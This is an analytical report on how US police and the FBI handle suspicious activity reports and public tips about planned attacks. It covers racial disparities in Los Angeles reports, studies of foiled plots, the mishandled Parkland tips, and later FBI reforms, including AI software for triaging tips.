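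An earlier Brennan Center for Justice study, *National Security and Local Police* (2013), surveyed 16 large police departments, 19 fusion centers and 14 FBI-led task forces and found that they collected information under varying standards with little oversight. Because the study reviewed rules and practices, it could show that the system left room for bias, but it did not measure that bias.

One of the few counts of who gets reported comes from the Mall of America in Minnesota. According to *Ending Fusion Center Abuses*, 65% of the reports made there by security guards and local police over five years involved people of color. More than 80% of Minnesotans were white at the time, but many of the mall's visitors come from other states and countries. The people reported should therefore be compared with the mall's visitors, and ideally with those who behaved in the same way and went unreported.

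### Who was reported in Los Angeles

Los Angeles has the best public data, because the police department's civilian inspector general has repeatedly read every report from a given period and published breakdowns. The first, *Suspicious Activity Reporting System Audit* (Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, 2013), covered 78 reports from four months of 2012. Analysts approved 68 of them, including 29 for threats, eight for photography and six for observation. The police made 19 arrests linked to SARs that year, all related to threats, bomb threats or explosives.

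The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, used this audit to argue that over 82% of the reports were about people who were not white. The audit's chart covered only the 39 people whom the reports named, and about 71% of the city's residents were not white (counting Hispanic residents as non-white) in the 2010 census. At that rate, about 28 of the 39 would be non-white. The actual number was 32, a difference that chance could easily produce. The coalition's stronger point was that Black people were the largest group, although they made up only about a tenth of the city.

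The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Suspicious Activity Reports 2016* (2019) is more informative. It covered all 348 reports from 2016 and 2017 and recorded the descent of the main person in each, often as perceived by the member of the public who called the police. "Affirmed" reports are those police analysts judged to meet the criteria.

| Recorded descent | Reports | Affirmed | Share affirmed |
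|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 89 | 44 | 49% |
| White | 65 | 32 | 49% |
| Hispanic | 50 | 18 | 36% |
| Black | 35 | 19 | 54% |
| Middle Eastern or Persian | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| Asian or Afghan | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| Unknown | 95 | 48 | 51% |

The inspector general read the notes on the 89 people whose descent the police had listed as "Other" and found that 53% were explicitly described as Middle Eastern. Adding these roughly 47 people to the few already recorded as Middle Eastern gives about 54 of the 253 people whose descent the police recorded, or 21%. The census had no Middle Eastern category, so there is no exact benchmark. If 5% of the people whom observers could have reported were Middle Eastern, a 21% share would mean that observers reported Middle Eastern people about five times as often, per person, as everyone else.

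Comparing only white and non-white people would have hidden the large excess of Middle Eastern people among those reported. About 74% of people in the reports whose descent was recorded were not white, close to the figure for the city. Hispanic residents were nearly half the population but accounted for only a fifth of the reports, which offset that excess.

Most of the disparity probably began with the public, who initiated about 84% of the reports. Police analysts then affirmed the same share of reports about "Other" people as about white people. The two sets of reports may have been equally strong, or the analysts may have shared the public's assumptions. If callers had reported Middle Eastern people on thinner evidence, an impartial analyst should have rejected more of those reports. The audit cannot settle which explanation is right because it did not cover which reports turned out to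 concern real threats.

The disparity persisted in a much smaller set of reports from 2022 and 2023. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Suspicious Activity Reports 2022* (2024) lists 56 people. Of the 44 whose race was determined, 12 (27%) were Middle Eastern. These numbers are small, and the events reported may explain part of the figure.

### Whether the safeguards work

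Officials have tightened the federal standard twice. The first version, in January 2008, covered behavior that "may be indicative" of planning for terrorism or crime. After meetings with civil liberties groups, PM-ISE changed this to "reasonably indicative" in May 2009. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit noted that the ACLU had suggested that phrase, while also asking that police have reasonable suspicion before reporting certain kinds of information. PM-ISE defended the new threshold in a July 2010 privacy analysis, which the Gill plaintiffs called an after-the-fact rationalization. The court did not rule on that objection because a third version had replaced the second in February 2015 and came with a fuller explanation. The 2015 version narrowed the photography category to pictures taken in an "unusual or surreptitious manner" that suggests terrorism or other crime.

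Under Los Angeles police rules, which follow the federal ones, officers should not treat race, ethnicity, national origin or religion as grounds for suspicion, although they may use these traits to describe someone. They also should not report protected activities such as speech or worship unless specific facts point to terrorism.

Los Angeles did well when measured against the written rules. The inspector general agreed with 97% of decisions in the *Review of Suspicious Activity Reports, Fiscal Year 2013/2014* (2015), 98% in the 2019 audit and 100% in 2024. According to KPCC's *Terrorism*, the inspector general said at the time of the 2015 audit that he had found no evidence of racial profiling and no case in which a photograph alone had led to a SAR.

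These audits could detect reports whose text broke the rules, but they had little chance of detecting bias. Suppose a guard reports a bearded man for filming a security camera but ignores a clean-shaven man who does the same. The report would pass the audit because it describes a listed behavior and need not mention race. Auditors would miss the bias because no file records that the guard ignored the second man.

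Compliance was also weaker for reports about photography than the overall rate suggests. In the 2019 audit, the inspector general disagreed with seven of the 172 affirmed reports. Four of those seven, all from 2016, involved people taking photographs or video in public. Police had classed 21 affirmed reports from that year mainly as photography. If all four were among them, the error rate for photography was nearly one in five.

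Police could also bypass the filter. The inspector general found that police had rejected 19 reports as SARs but sent the details to the regional fusion center through a separate channel for tips, and 14 of these reports identified the person. Federal guidelines allow such sharing, and some of the reports described alarming statements, such as support for a terrorist group. Still, keeping a name out of one database offers limited protection if police can send it to the same office through another channel.

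Independent checks have been patchy. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2021) complained in a June letter that the inspector general had published no annual review for any year after 2017. According to the 2024 audit, the police kept no log of SARs, which made it hard to verify that the inspector general had seen them all. Checks were weaker elsewhere. Patel and colleagues found that DHS's annual assessment of fusion centers relied almost entirely on what the centers reported about themselves, and that Massachusetts' main center refused to give a state auditor access to its systems.

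Los Angeles' reports fell from 246 in 2015 to 22 in 2023, the clearest sign that stricter rules changed behavior. The share that analysts affirmed rose from 43% to 68% over the same period, though the number affirmed fell from 107 to 15. Since 2020, officers have had to consult a specialist unit before writing a SAR, which probably screened out weak reports. But the decline had started earlier, and some people may have gone directly to the FBI. Fewer innocent people entered the files, but nobody knows whether the police also missed more real threats.

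### Domestic terrorism reporting since 2025

On September 25, 2025, two weeks after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed a memorandum titled *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence*. It directs the Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate political violence and the networks that organize and fund it. It also lists beliefs it calls common threads in such violence, including "anti-capitalism", "anti-Christianity" and extremism on migration, race and gender.

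In December 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told the FBI to carry out the policy by making it easier for witnesses and "citizen journalists" to send recordings to its tip line. She also told it to offer cash rewards for information leading to the arrest of leaders of domestic terrorist organizations.

The administration says the policy responds to a series of assassinations and attacks and targets organized violence. The ACLU, the Brennan Center and other critics reply that the listed beliefs are lawful and widely held, and that the memorandum encourages officials to investigate political opponents. The two positions are partly compatible, because an investigation of real violence can start from a poor indicator. Millions of Americans dislike capitalism and almost none of them will attack anyone, so the belief is even less useful than photography for identifying an attacker. Observers' own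 politics are also more likely to affect how they judge beliefs than how they judge photography.

The rewards could increase false reports as well as true ones. The FBI pays only for an arrest, which gives it some protection against paying for bad tips but doesn't protect people whom tipsters wrongly name.

### How false reports discourage true ones

False positives can also reduce recall. Relatives and friends, who are already reluctant to report, may stay silent if they have seen the police question harmless members of their community.

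For *Legitimacy and Deterrence Effects in Counterterrorism Policing*, Tyler, Schulhofer and Huq (2010) surveyed 300 Muslim Americans in New York. Those who thought the police made and applied counterterrorism policy fairly were more willing to cooperate, including by alerting the police to possible threats. Religiosity and political background were at most weakly related to willingness. For *Community Reporting Thresholds*, Thomas, Grossman and colleagues (2017) interviewed people in Britain about how they would respond if someone close to them became involved in violent extremism. Most saw the police as a last resort, after talking to the person, the family and trusted members of the community. They generally preferred speaking face to face with a local officer to calling a national hotline.

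Both studies asked people what they would do in a situation few of them will ever face. The New York survey also cannot establish cause and effect, since people who already trust the police may judge the same conduct more kindly. Nobody has shown how many real tips a given number of mistaken reports prevents.

Mistrust has disrupted reporting between agencies, however. New York's fusion center refused in 2009 to forward SARs to eGuardian until it knew whether the system had an approved privacy policy, according to documents released to the ACLU. Minnesota's fusion center declined to enter reports in eGuardian in 2012 but kept sharing terrorism reports directly with the local FBI office. At a meeting in St. Louis, state and local officials walked out after an FBI official told them to send everything without reviewing it first.

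## Attacks stopped by tips

Auditors of the national system started from reports and could seldom tell whether any of them had exposed a plot. Other researchers have started from attacks and foiled plots and looked for what first brought each one to the authorities' attention. Public reporting looks much more valuable in these studies, because tips first alerted the authorities to a large share of the plots that police stopped.

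### RAND's 640 plots

RAND, a nonprofit research organization, studied 640 plots to attack people in public places in the US from 1995 to 2020. More than half failed before anyone got hurt, and tips from the public stopped two-thirds of those, according to Irving, who wrote about the study for RAND. The National Institute of Justice, which is part of the Justice Department and paid for the research, gives the share as almost two-thirds in *Five Things About Protecting Against Mass Attacks* (2023).

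RAND's *About the Mass Attacks Defense Toolkit* describes a study of plots that endangered, or were meant to endanger, at least four people in a public place, including schools and workplaces. The researchers left out terrorist plots before 2002, gang violence and most domestic violence. Most cases came from 27 existing databases, and the researchers found others by searching Google for phrases such as "foiled attack" and "prevented mass shooting". Four coders spent 20 to 25 minutes on each case, reading news stories and reports to fill in 33 variables. The team later rechecked 50 random cases in depth and went back over the clues that had exposed the foiled plots.

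This is careful work on a subject that has no official register, and the main finding would probably hold even if a fair number of cases were miscoded. The exact shares are less certain because they depend on which plots got into the database. RAND searched further for foiled plots only for 2016 to 2020. It also never ran out of school cases, because police judge so many school threats credible, and each of those met the study's definition of a foiled plot. Classmates and parents often hear about such threats first, so the share of plots foiled by the public probably rises with the number of school cases RAND included.

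Press coverage also affects the data. RAND trained machine-learning models to predict casualties from the written case descriptions, but the results were unusable. Its best explanation was that deadlier attacks had longer descriptions. Foiled plots get less coverage, and a short news story may report that police acted on "a tip" without identifying who gave it or what else the police already knew.

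### Terrorist plots

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011), an earlier and smaller study for the Institute for Homeland Security Solutions, examined 86 terrorist plots against US targets between 1999 and 2009. Attackers carried out 18 of the plots, and the authorities foiled the other 68. In more than 80% of the foiled plots, the first clue came from law enforcement or the public.

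That figure combines very different sources. Members of the public supplied the first clue in 20 of the 68 plots, or 29%. Federal law enforcement supplied it in another 20, state and local police in 15, and intelligence agencies in 13. The researchers used only public sources, so they probably undercounted plots that intelligence agencies stopped in secret.

*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) collected 176 unsuccessful plots against Americans at home and abroad from 1987 to October 2010. Fifteen attacks failed in the attempt, and the plotters called off nine others. The authorities stopped 128, including 89 in the United States. Tips, informants or undercover agents played a part in 66 of those 89 cases (74%), compared with 11 that involved intercepted communications and seven that involved the interrogation of detainees.

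Dahl counted tips, informants and undercover agents together, although a worried brother who calls the FBI is a very different source from an informant whom the FBI pays to join a group. The 74% is therefore an upper limit on the share of these plots in which public tips helped, and the true share may be much lower. The sources also overlap, since the FBI often sends in an informant after a tip from the public.

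| Study | Plots studied | Plots the authorities or others stopped | Role of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 640 mass attack plots, 1995–2020 | More than half | Reports from the public stopped almost two-thirds of these |
| Strom and colleagues | 86 terrorist plots, 1999–2009 | 68 | The public gave the first clue in 29% of these |
| Dahl | 176 failed terrorist plots, 1987–2010 | 128 (89 in the US) | Tips, informants or undercover agents helped in 74% of the US cases |

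The public's share is more than twice as high in RAND's study as in Strom's, probably mainly because the studies cover different types of plot. A student who plans to attack a school spends every day among people who have no sympathy for the plan and may well be its targets. Members of an extremist group mostly confide in each other, so police are more likely to learn of their plans from an informant.

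Both terrorism studies found little evidence that analysts stop plots by connecting scattered pieces of information. Linking a suspect to another investigation or to earlier intelligence triggered the full investigation in only three of Strom's 68 cases. Dahl concluded that most plots fail because someone gives the authorities precise information about what particular people are planning. Plots stopped in secret may be missing here too, but matching records, which might have helped when Hani Hanjour got a speeding ticket, exposed very few of the publicly known plots.

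### Which behaviors exposed the plots

In 29 of the 68 foiled plots, the first clue was a report of a specific plot. Twelve of these reports were tips from the public, and another 12 came about because the plotter tried to recruit someone who turned out to be an informant or undercover agent. Ordinary policing exposed 12 plots. Police discovered half of these while investigating crimes the plotters had committed in preparation, such as robbery or counterfeiting, and the other half by luck during unrelated work such as traffic stops.

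Only 10 of the 68 cases began with a report of suspicious activity, and only one of those reports involved possible surveillance of a target. Strom and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, given how much attention surveillance had received. GAO later found that observation or surveillance was the most common category of terrorism-related SAR. Comparing the two findings is a little unfair, because nearly all the plots predate the national system. Still, the comparison suggests that the system was collecting many reports of a kind that had rarely exposed a plot.

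*Suspicious Preoperational Activities and Law Enforcement Interdiction of Terrorist Plots* (Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues, 2018) used US cases from 1972 to 2013 to test which of the 16 official categories of suspicious behavior were associated with interdiction and which with a completed attack. Threats, surveillance, and recruitment or fundraising all predicted that police would stop the plot. Misrepresentation, which includes making and using false documents, was associated with completed attacks.

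Most of these results make sense. Someone who makes threats or looks for recruits is telling other people about the plan, while false papers help a plotter avoid attention and may also be a sign of careful planning. The result for surveillance of targets is harder to reconcile with Strom's single case. Scouting a target may lead to arrest without a passer-by's call, for example because it takes time and gives an informant more to report. The association may also exist partly because investigations produce records of scouting. When the FBI watches a group for a year before arresting it, agents record every visit to a target, and those visits enter the court file. Nobody keeps such a record of an attacker unknown to the police.

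The test also compared plotters only with other plotters, so it can suggest which terrorists get caught but not how to tell a terrorist from an innocent person.

*The Mobilization Puzzle*, a later study by Jensen, Doody and colleagues (2023), recorded the official warning behaviors for 1,433 ideologically motivated crimes and plots in the US between 1990 and 2021. It included a partial comparison group of cases in which people made vague threats but never began to prepare. Plots to kill or injure four or more people often involved making a threat beforehand, planning online and getting a gun. They rarely involved photographing targets, testing security or trying to get into secure buildings. Surveillance and security testing were more typical of property crimes.

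Photography is therefore a poor warning sign. Reports of photography led to some of the worst intrusions on innocent people, and it is uncommon among the attackers the public most wants to stop, since a mass shooter who picks a shop or a church has little need to scout it.

RAND's *What Warning Signs Look Like and Where They Have Come From*, which draws on the same evidence, advises the public to look for signs of intent combined with signs of preparation, such as a threat to kill many people from someone who also shows off the gun he plans to use. Plotters more often reveal threats to friends, relatives, classmates or coworkers than threaten the target directly. RAND left mental health symptoms and demographic traits off its list because they fit many millions of Americans.

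### What the people who reported knew

In July 2011 Naser Abdo, a soldier absent without leave, bought six pounds of smokeless gunpowder at a gun shop in Killeen, Texas, near the Fort Hood army base. Greg Ebert, a shop employee and retired police officer, noticed that Abdo didn't seem to know what the powder was. People who buy it usually load their own ammunition and know which type they want. Ebert called the police, who found Abdo at a motel with materials for a bomb. He had planned to attack a restaurant popular with soldiers, and a judge sentenced him to life in prison the following year.

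Ebert knew how his customers normally behaved, though he knew nothing about Abdo's life or beliefs. A passer-by outside the shop would have seen only a man carrying a bag. The shop's staff may also have been more alert because it had sold the pistol that another soldier, Nidal Hasan, used to kill 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009.

A nervous beginner might have behaved much as Abdo did, and Ebert could not have told the difference. The tip worked partly because the police could check it quickly. If Abdo had been a beginner, they would probably have found a man with some gunpowder and no bomb parts.

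Tips like Ebert's seem to be rare. None of the 68 foiled plots that Strom's team studied was first discovered through a report of stockpiled weapons or materials, although investigators often found stockpiles when they searched a suspect's home or car for other reasons. Strom's team could not explain this. One likely reason is that sellers usually see one purchase at a time, and most purchases look normal. RAND points out that even a large arsenal may belong to a hunter or collector.

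In the second case, a grandmother called for help after finding her grandson's written plan for a school attack. He had written, "I'm preparing myself." According to Irving, the plan included zip ties for the doors, bombs under the bleachers and a date in April to coincide with the anniversary of the Columbine shooting.

Her grandson had written down what he planned, so she didn't have to infer it from a legal purchase. She could also judge whether it was a story, a joke or something he might do, which a stranger could not have done. But reporting him was much harder for her than reporting a customer was for Ebert. Irving notes that earlier research found people are much more likely to talk to a potential shooter themselves, or to do nothing, than to report him. The British interviews on violent extremism found the same reluctance.

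The best-known tip in Dahl's study came from someone between these two positions. In January 2006 a group of men asked a Circuit City electronics store in New Jersey to copy a videotape to DVD. The employee who made the copy saw men firing what he took to be automatic rifles and chanting. Unsure what to do, he went home and talked to his family, and decided that judging the threat was "not my job or decision to make". The next day he told his managers and called the police.

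The employee was a stranger who had seen something private, but the video did not describe a plot. The FBI spent 15 months finding out whether there was one. It placed two informants among the men, and one informant recorded more than 100 hours of conversation. Five of the six men were convicted of conspiring to kill soldiers at the Fort Dix army base. Defense lawyers in such cases often argue that informants led their clients into crimes. A clue like this can be very useful, but only to an agency with the resources to investigate it at length.

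### School tip lines

Schools have tried to make reporting easier for students, who are most likely to hear of a planned attack. Anonymous tip lines, such as Colorado's Safe2Tell and the Say Something system, let students report a classmate without calling the police.

*Securing schools, protecting minds*, a review of ways to keep weapons out of schools, describes a study by Thulin and colleagues of the Say Something tip system in one southeastern state. The system covered 103 school districts and 156 charter schools. Between 2019 and 2023 it led to 1,039 confirmed mental health interventions, averted 38 acts of school violence and prevented six planned attacks.

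Some of these outcomes are easier to verify than others. The 38 acts of violence include cases in which staff recovered a weapon on school grounds, which is physical evidence. To count a planned attack as prevented, someone has to judge what a student would have done. The researchers also worked after the fact from administrative records, which can't show how many students would have told a teacher or parent without the tip line.

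Even if all six attacks were real, the tip line led to about 170 mental health interventions for each one. The interventions that didn't stop an attack weren't failures, because a student in crisis needs help whether or not he plans to hurt anyone. Mistaken reports are also more acceptable in a school tip line than in a police system, since talking to a counselor usually does an innocent student less harm than an entry in a terrorism database would.

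### What studies of foiled plots leave out

Dahl acknowledged a basic weakness in studying only failed attacks. If tips were just as common before successful attacks, finding them before failed ones would not be evidence that tips help stop attacks. Researchers have to compare failed and successful attacks to learn whether tips work.

Jensen and colleagues found that a tip from a bystander reduced the likelihood of a plot's success by more than 90%, and that an informant had a similar effect. This is good evidence that tips stop attacks, though it probably overstates how many. A plotter who talks too much may be careless in other ways, and longer plots give friends more time to report them. Researchers also learn about tips mainly from prosecutions, which leave out attackers who die at the scene.

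Comparisons of successful and failed plots still leave out tips that were wrong. In 2005 authorities in California received a detailed, alarming tip that six people had been smuggled in from Mexico to obtain nuclear material and were heading for Boston. The tip was a hoax, and Dahl left it out of the study. Strom and colleagues likewise excluded hoaxes and cases that ended in acquittal. These exclusions made sense for studying how real plots fail, but without the mistaken tips, no one can use the data to calculate precision, the share of tips that were right.

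RAND looked for false positives, which it defined as cases in which police arrested someone or went beyond a preliminary investigation, and the person turned out not to be planning an attack. Most mistaken tips never get that far. An officer makes a call or knocks on a door, finds nothing and closes the file, and no newspaper reports it. The false positives in RAND's data are therefore a small and unusually serious subset of mistaken tips.

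Some foiled plots might also have come to nothing without police intervention. In 2001 someone wrote anonymously to the FBI that men from Lackawanna, New York, had gone to an al-Qaeda training camp. The tip was correct, and President Bush later claimed that the arrests had broken up a terrorist cell. Dahl used the case to show how intelligence foils plots, but also reported that the six men were not actively planning an attack when they were arrested and that there was no firm evidence they intended one.

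Sting operations raise the same doubt. *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Department of Homeland Security* (Dahl, 2021) updates the count to 230 unsuccessful plots in the US between September 11, 2001, and the end of 2020. Many of them ended in FBI stings. In 2017, for example, an Oklahoma man tried to blow up a bank with a fake bomb the FBI had given him. Courts have rarely accepted that stings amount to entrapment. The man clearly meant to kill people, but it is less clear that he would ever have built a working bomb on his own.

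Strom's team estimated that the authorities stop about 80% of plots (68 of 86), but that share falls if some of the stopped plots would have collapsed anyway. If half of the 68 would have collapsed, the authorities stopped 34 of 52 serious plots, or 65%. If three-quarters would have collapsed, they stopped 17 of 35, or 49%. Stopping 49% would still be a considerable achievement, but it would mean that just over half of the serious plots got through.

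These studies could also undercount how often people who know a plotter prevent an attack. A plotter who gives up after an argument with a friend, or whose family persuades him to see a doctor, never appears in any database.

### Why most tips still lead nowhere

Most foiled mass attacks came to light through the public, but public tips have low precision, meaning that almost none of them expose an attack. Both are true because there are few foiled plots and an enormous number of tips. In September 2019, after three mass killings, TribLive's *U.S. police assess rise in threat tips after 3 mass killings* reported that the FBI was receiving about 22,000 tips a week about potential violence, a rate of roughly 1.1 million a year.

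Suppose that police foil 100 mass attacks a year, a number invented for illustration, and that the public exposes two-thirds of them, as in RAND's data. Even if all 67 of those tips went to the FBI, only about one in 17,000 of the tips it receives would expose a mass attack. With ten times as many plots, the ratio would still be only one in 1,700. Many of the other tips may concern other real dangers, such as a suicide or an assault.

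Three members of Strom's team had earlier analyzed more than 1.3 million emergency calls made to police in Washington, DC, during a 20-month period. Callers reported a suspicious person or vehicle more than 40,000 times. The researchers classed fewer than 200 calls as potentially related to terrorism, mostly because the callers described someone photographing or filming important sites, and none was confirmed as terrorism. For most of these calls, the responding officer found nobody there.

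Reading every tip with equal care is therefore a poor use of time, and the foiled plots suggest reading tips about specific plans first. In Strom and colleagues' study, 12 of the 20 plots exposed by the public came to light because someone reported a specific plan. Specific tips can still be hoaxes, as the Boston case shows, but they usually give an investigator a name, a place or a document to check.

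Even a good tip takes work to check. In half of the foiled plots that Strom's team studied, the first clue was too weak to justify a full investigation, and police had to search, watch or question someone before they had enough to justify one. The team also found that tips and other clues had reached the authorities before seven of the 18 attacks that went ahead.

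## Warnings the FBI received and did not act on

On February 14, 2018, Nikolas Cruz killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida, where he had been a student. The FBI had received two tips about him. One came 40 days before the shooting from a woman who knew him, but no agent saw it. She gave his name and said he might attack a school, the kind of tip that exposed many of the foiled plots.

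### The two tips about Nikolas Cruz

In September 2017 Ben Bennight, a bail bondsman in Mississippi, found a comment from a user named "nikolas cruz" under one of his YouTube videos. It read, "Im going to be a professional school shooter." Bowdich (2018), the FBI's deputy director, says in *Statement of David Bowdich* that an agent and a local officer interviewed Bennight, and that the agent searched FBI databases and public sources. The agent closed the lead on October 11, believing that nobody could identify the commenter.

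Google, which owns YouTube, later said it would have given the FBI information about the commenter in an emergency or in response to a legal demand, according to the Miami Herald's *FBI call center*. The agents did not ask because they thought local federal prosecutors were unlikely to agree to the request, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Chairmen Gowdy and Goodlatte Release Key Takeaways from FBI Briefing* (2018). YouTube's menu for reporting comments had no option for a threat of violence, so the comment was marked as spam and Google never considered whether to tell the police.

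On January 5, 2018, a close friend of Cruz's family called the FBI's national tip line. She said that Cruz had bought several weapons, had threatened his mother with a rifle, was mutilating small animals and wanted to kill people. She was afraid of him "getting into a school and just shooting the place up." She had already contacted the Parkland police, and she told the operator that she just wanted someone to look into it.

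The operator searched the FBI's databases and found the closed lead from Mississippi. Bowdich told senators that she then spoke to her supervisor and they closed the matter as having "no lead value", according to The Hill's *Deputy FBI director on Parkland shooting*. Nobody sent the tip to the Miami field office or called the Parkland police. The FBI later said that its staff should have treated the call as a potential threat to life and forwarded it to Miami.

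The failure therefore came at the FBI's initial screening, after the public had reported its concerns and the operator had connected the two tips. The reasons are less clear. The operator had not asked the standard probing questions, and nobody made a record of her conversation with the supervisor. Their recollections cannot settle the matter because the two gave differing accounts, Jefferson Public Radio (2018) reported.

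Bowdich told the senators that the operator and supervisor had discussed that the local police already knew, so they may have assumed that someone else was dealing with Cruz. The closed lead may also have reassured them, but it should have worried them. The agent in Mississippi had closed it because he couldn't find the author, not because he had judged the author harmless, and the caller had now identified a real person with the same name. The operator also had to decide whether to tell the police about someone who had not yet attacked anyone. OpenAI later faced the same decision about one of its users.

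Forwarding the tip might not have saved anyone. The Miami Herald reported that the Broward Sheriff's Office, which policed the area, had failed to follow up on several similar warnings. Bowdich said the FBI would never know whether an investigation would have prevented the shooting.

### The load on the tip line

Until 2012 each FBI field office handled its own tips, which could overwhelm its agents. The bureau then moved the work to a single call center, where more than 150 staff answered 766,888 calls in 2017, according to the Associated Press' *A look at FBI call center that failed to flag tip*. About 735,000 more tips arrived electronically, according to Bowdich's statement, for a total of about 1.5 million. If 160 people had shared these equally and worked 230 days a year, each would have handled about 40 tips a day, or one every 12 minutes.

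Published figures disagree on how many tips were passed on after this first reading. The Miami Herald reported that 20,000 to 30,000 a year, or about 2% of the total, went to field offices or other agencies. Bowdich estimated that one call in ten became a lead, according to WHYY's *After mishandling Parkland shooter tip, FBI answers questions from Congress*, which would mean more than 76,000 leads from calls alone. The two sources may have been counting different things. On either figure, operators closed at least nine calls in ten, usually without an agent seeing them.

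Chris Swecker, a former senior FBI official, tried the system after the shooting and heard seven or eight recorded prompts, none of them about whether the call concerned a threat of violence. He argued that callers reporting such threats should reach an agent or an experienced analyst immediately. This would have required few resources and would have separated the call about Cruz from reports of fraud before anyone had to judge it.

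The FBI receives more tips after attacks. Calls rose 70% in the week after the August 2019 shootings in El Paso and Dayton, Security Magazine reported. An undated HSToday article, written after the Parkland reforms, puts the normal volume at about 3,100 calls and online tips a day. By September 2024 the average was 4,300, with a recent one-day record of more than 7,000, according to The Washington Times (2024). But the average was already about 4,100 in 2017, so it had grown only about 5% by 2024, much less than a comparison with the 3,100 figure would suggest.

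### Changes after Parkland

The FBI immediately doubled the number of agents who supervised the review of tips. It later turned the call center into the National Threat Operations Center, with more staff, longer training and a new online form. Examiners now work in groups of eight to ten with a supervising agent, so they can ask an experienced investigator about a doubtful call. In January 2019 the FBI told field offices to assess every reported threat to life, and take all necessary steps to deal with it, within 24 hours.

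The bureau has since added AI language software that, an FBI official said in 2024, rereads the summary of each tip after an examiner has dealt with it, to check whether the examiner missed something. This addresses the mistake made in January 2018, but the software depends on the summary. If an operator asks too few questions, the summary may leave out details that would have caused alarm.

By 2026 the software was also scoring every tip so that examiners saw the most threatening ones first, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI*. The Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel credits AI with stopping attacks* reported that the FBI director credited AI with stopping a school massacre in North Carolina and a school shooting in New York. In both cases the FBI first received a tip. Patel's account does not establish that examiners would have dismissed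 the tips or reached them too late without the software, so it does not show that the software made the difference.

### Attackers the FBI had already assessed

Tips that pass the first filter can still be dropped at the next, when the FBI carries out an assessment to decide whether to investigate fully. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Identify Homegrown Violent Extremists* (2020) examined how well the FBI assessed people in the US inspired by foreign jihadist groups. Such people had carried out more than 20 attacks since September 11, 2001, and the FBI had assessed or investigated an attacker before at least six of them.

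| Attack | Person known to the FBI | FBI closed its inquiry | Time until the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood, November 2009 | Nidal Hasan | June 2009 | Under 5 months |
| Boston Marathon, April 2013 | Tamerlan Tsarnaev | June 2011 | 22 months |
| Garland, Texas, May 2015 | Elton Simpson | November 2014 | Reopened in March 2015 |
| Orlando nightclub, June 2016 | Omar Mateen | March 2014 | 27 months |
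| New York and New Jersey, September 2016 | Ahmad Rahami | September 2014 | 24 months |
| Fort Lauderdale airport, January 2017 | Esteban Santiago | November 2016 | 5 weeks |

Some of these inquiries were incomplete. The agent who assessed Tsarnaev did not interview his wife or former girlfriend, or ask about any plans to travel to Russia. When Tsarnaev went there, the agent took no action. He later said he would not have acted even if he had seen the travel alert, because the assessment was closed. But the agent's supervisors thought the trip deserved further investigation. The inspector general could not say whether the missing steps would have revealed anything.

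The long gaps before the Orlando and New York attacks suggest that a person can start planning an attack two years after an agent correctly found no plot. Some field offices therefore searched their databases again for people whose assessments they had closed. New York reopened a small percentage of its cases as a result. FBI headquarters ran the same kind of search for two other offices and had found nothing new after checking 63% of the files. Repeated searches also keep people under suspicion after the FBI has cleared them, and the bureau's lawyers warned about the effect on civil liberties.

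In 2017 the FBI reviewed all the counterterrorism assessments it had closed in the previous three years and found that 6% needed more work. Field offices then left nearly 40% of those cases untouched for 18 months, until the inspector general asked about them. When officials looked again, they decided that about two-thirds of the neglected cases did need further steps. Some led to new investigations.

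The true share of deficient assessments could be higher than 6%. Field offices mostly reviewed their own work, and one of the headquarters managers who checked them told auditors that he picked "easy" cases. Another manager widened his sample after noticing discrepancies and found more problems. An assessment was deficient if an agent skipped a step, such as an interview or a database search. Most of the people concerned were probably harmless, so a deficient assessment does not necessarily mean that the FBI missed an attacker.

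### How many assessments become investigations

The most recent figures come from GAO's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026), which GAO marked "For Official Use Only" and did not publish. Ryan Lovelace, a reporter at Racket News, obtained a copy. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that was suing for information about FBI assessments, posted it online in February 2026.

From 2018 through 2024, the FBI opened and closed about 127,000 assessments. About 124,000 were of the type agents use to follow up leads, including tips from the public, and 14% of these became investigations. FBI officials told GAO that many of the leads were not credible.

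The FBI opened about 17,700 lead-based assessments a year. If it received 1.5 million tips a year, at most about one tip in 85 led to an assessment, and one in 600 led to an investigation through an assessment. The real shares are lower because many assessments began with informants or other agencies. Many tips also concern crimes that the FBI passes to others.

About 6,800 of the assessments involved a threat to someone's life, and 12% of those became investigations. Surprisingly, this is no higher than the overall rate. One likely reason is that many threats to kill are not federal crimes, so the FBI may warn the intended victim and leave the case to local police. An assessment can therefore succeed without becoming an investigation, which makes the share that become investigations a poor measure of how many warnings were true.

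Agents can open an assessment on very little information. In an example from the FBI's rules, a marina owner reports that five Middle Eastern men have rented a boat and asked for charts. That report is not enough to open an assessment, but it may be if the men also asked him to circle military bases and nuclear plants. About 1,200 assessments involved politicians, religious groups, journalists or other sensitive subjects. Reason's *The FBI Bent Its Own Rules to Spy on 1100 Sensitive Targets* (2026) criticized the standard as too low.

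Justice Department reviewers checked 988 assessments and minor incidents and found that about 5% lacked a sufficient purpose and 7% involved methods the rules did not allow. Because these reviews check whether agents exceeded their authority, they would not identify an agent who followed every rule but closed the file on someone who later carried out an attack.

### Too many reports or poor handling

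The FBI may have missed these warnings because it receives more reports than it can examine properly, or because its staff mishandle good reports even when they have time to consider them. The first problem calls for fewer reports or more staff, and the second for better rules, training and supervision.

The FBI seems to have mishandled the call about Cruz rather than lost it in a queue, because the operator searched the records, found the earlier lead and consulted her supervisor. The Associated Press (2018) reported that Bowdich suggested bad judgment was to blame. The neglected assessments also suggest poor handling, because the FBI had already identified them as needing work.

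A 2023 Government Accountability Office report found that all ten federal agencies it examined had identified potential threats of violence before the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Some of the agencies, including the FBI, did not fully process the information or share it with the agencies that needed it.

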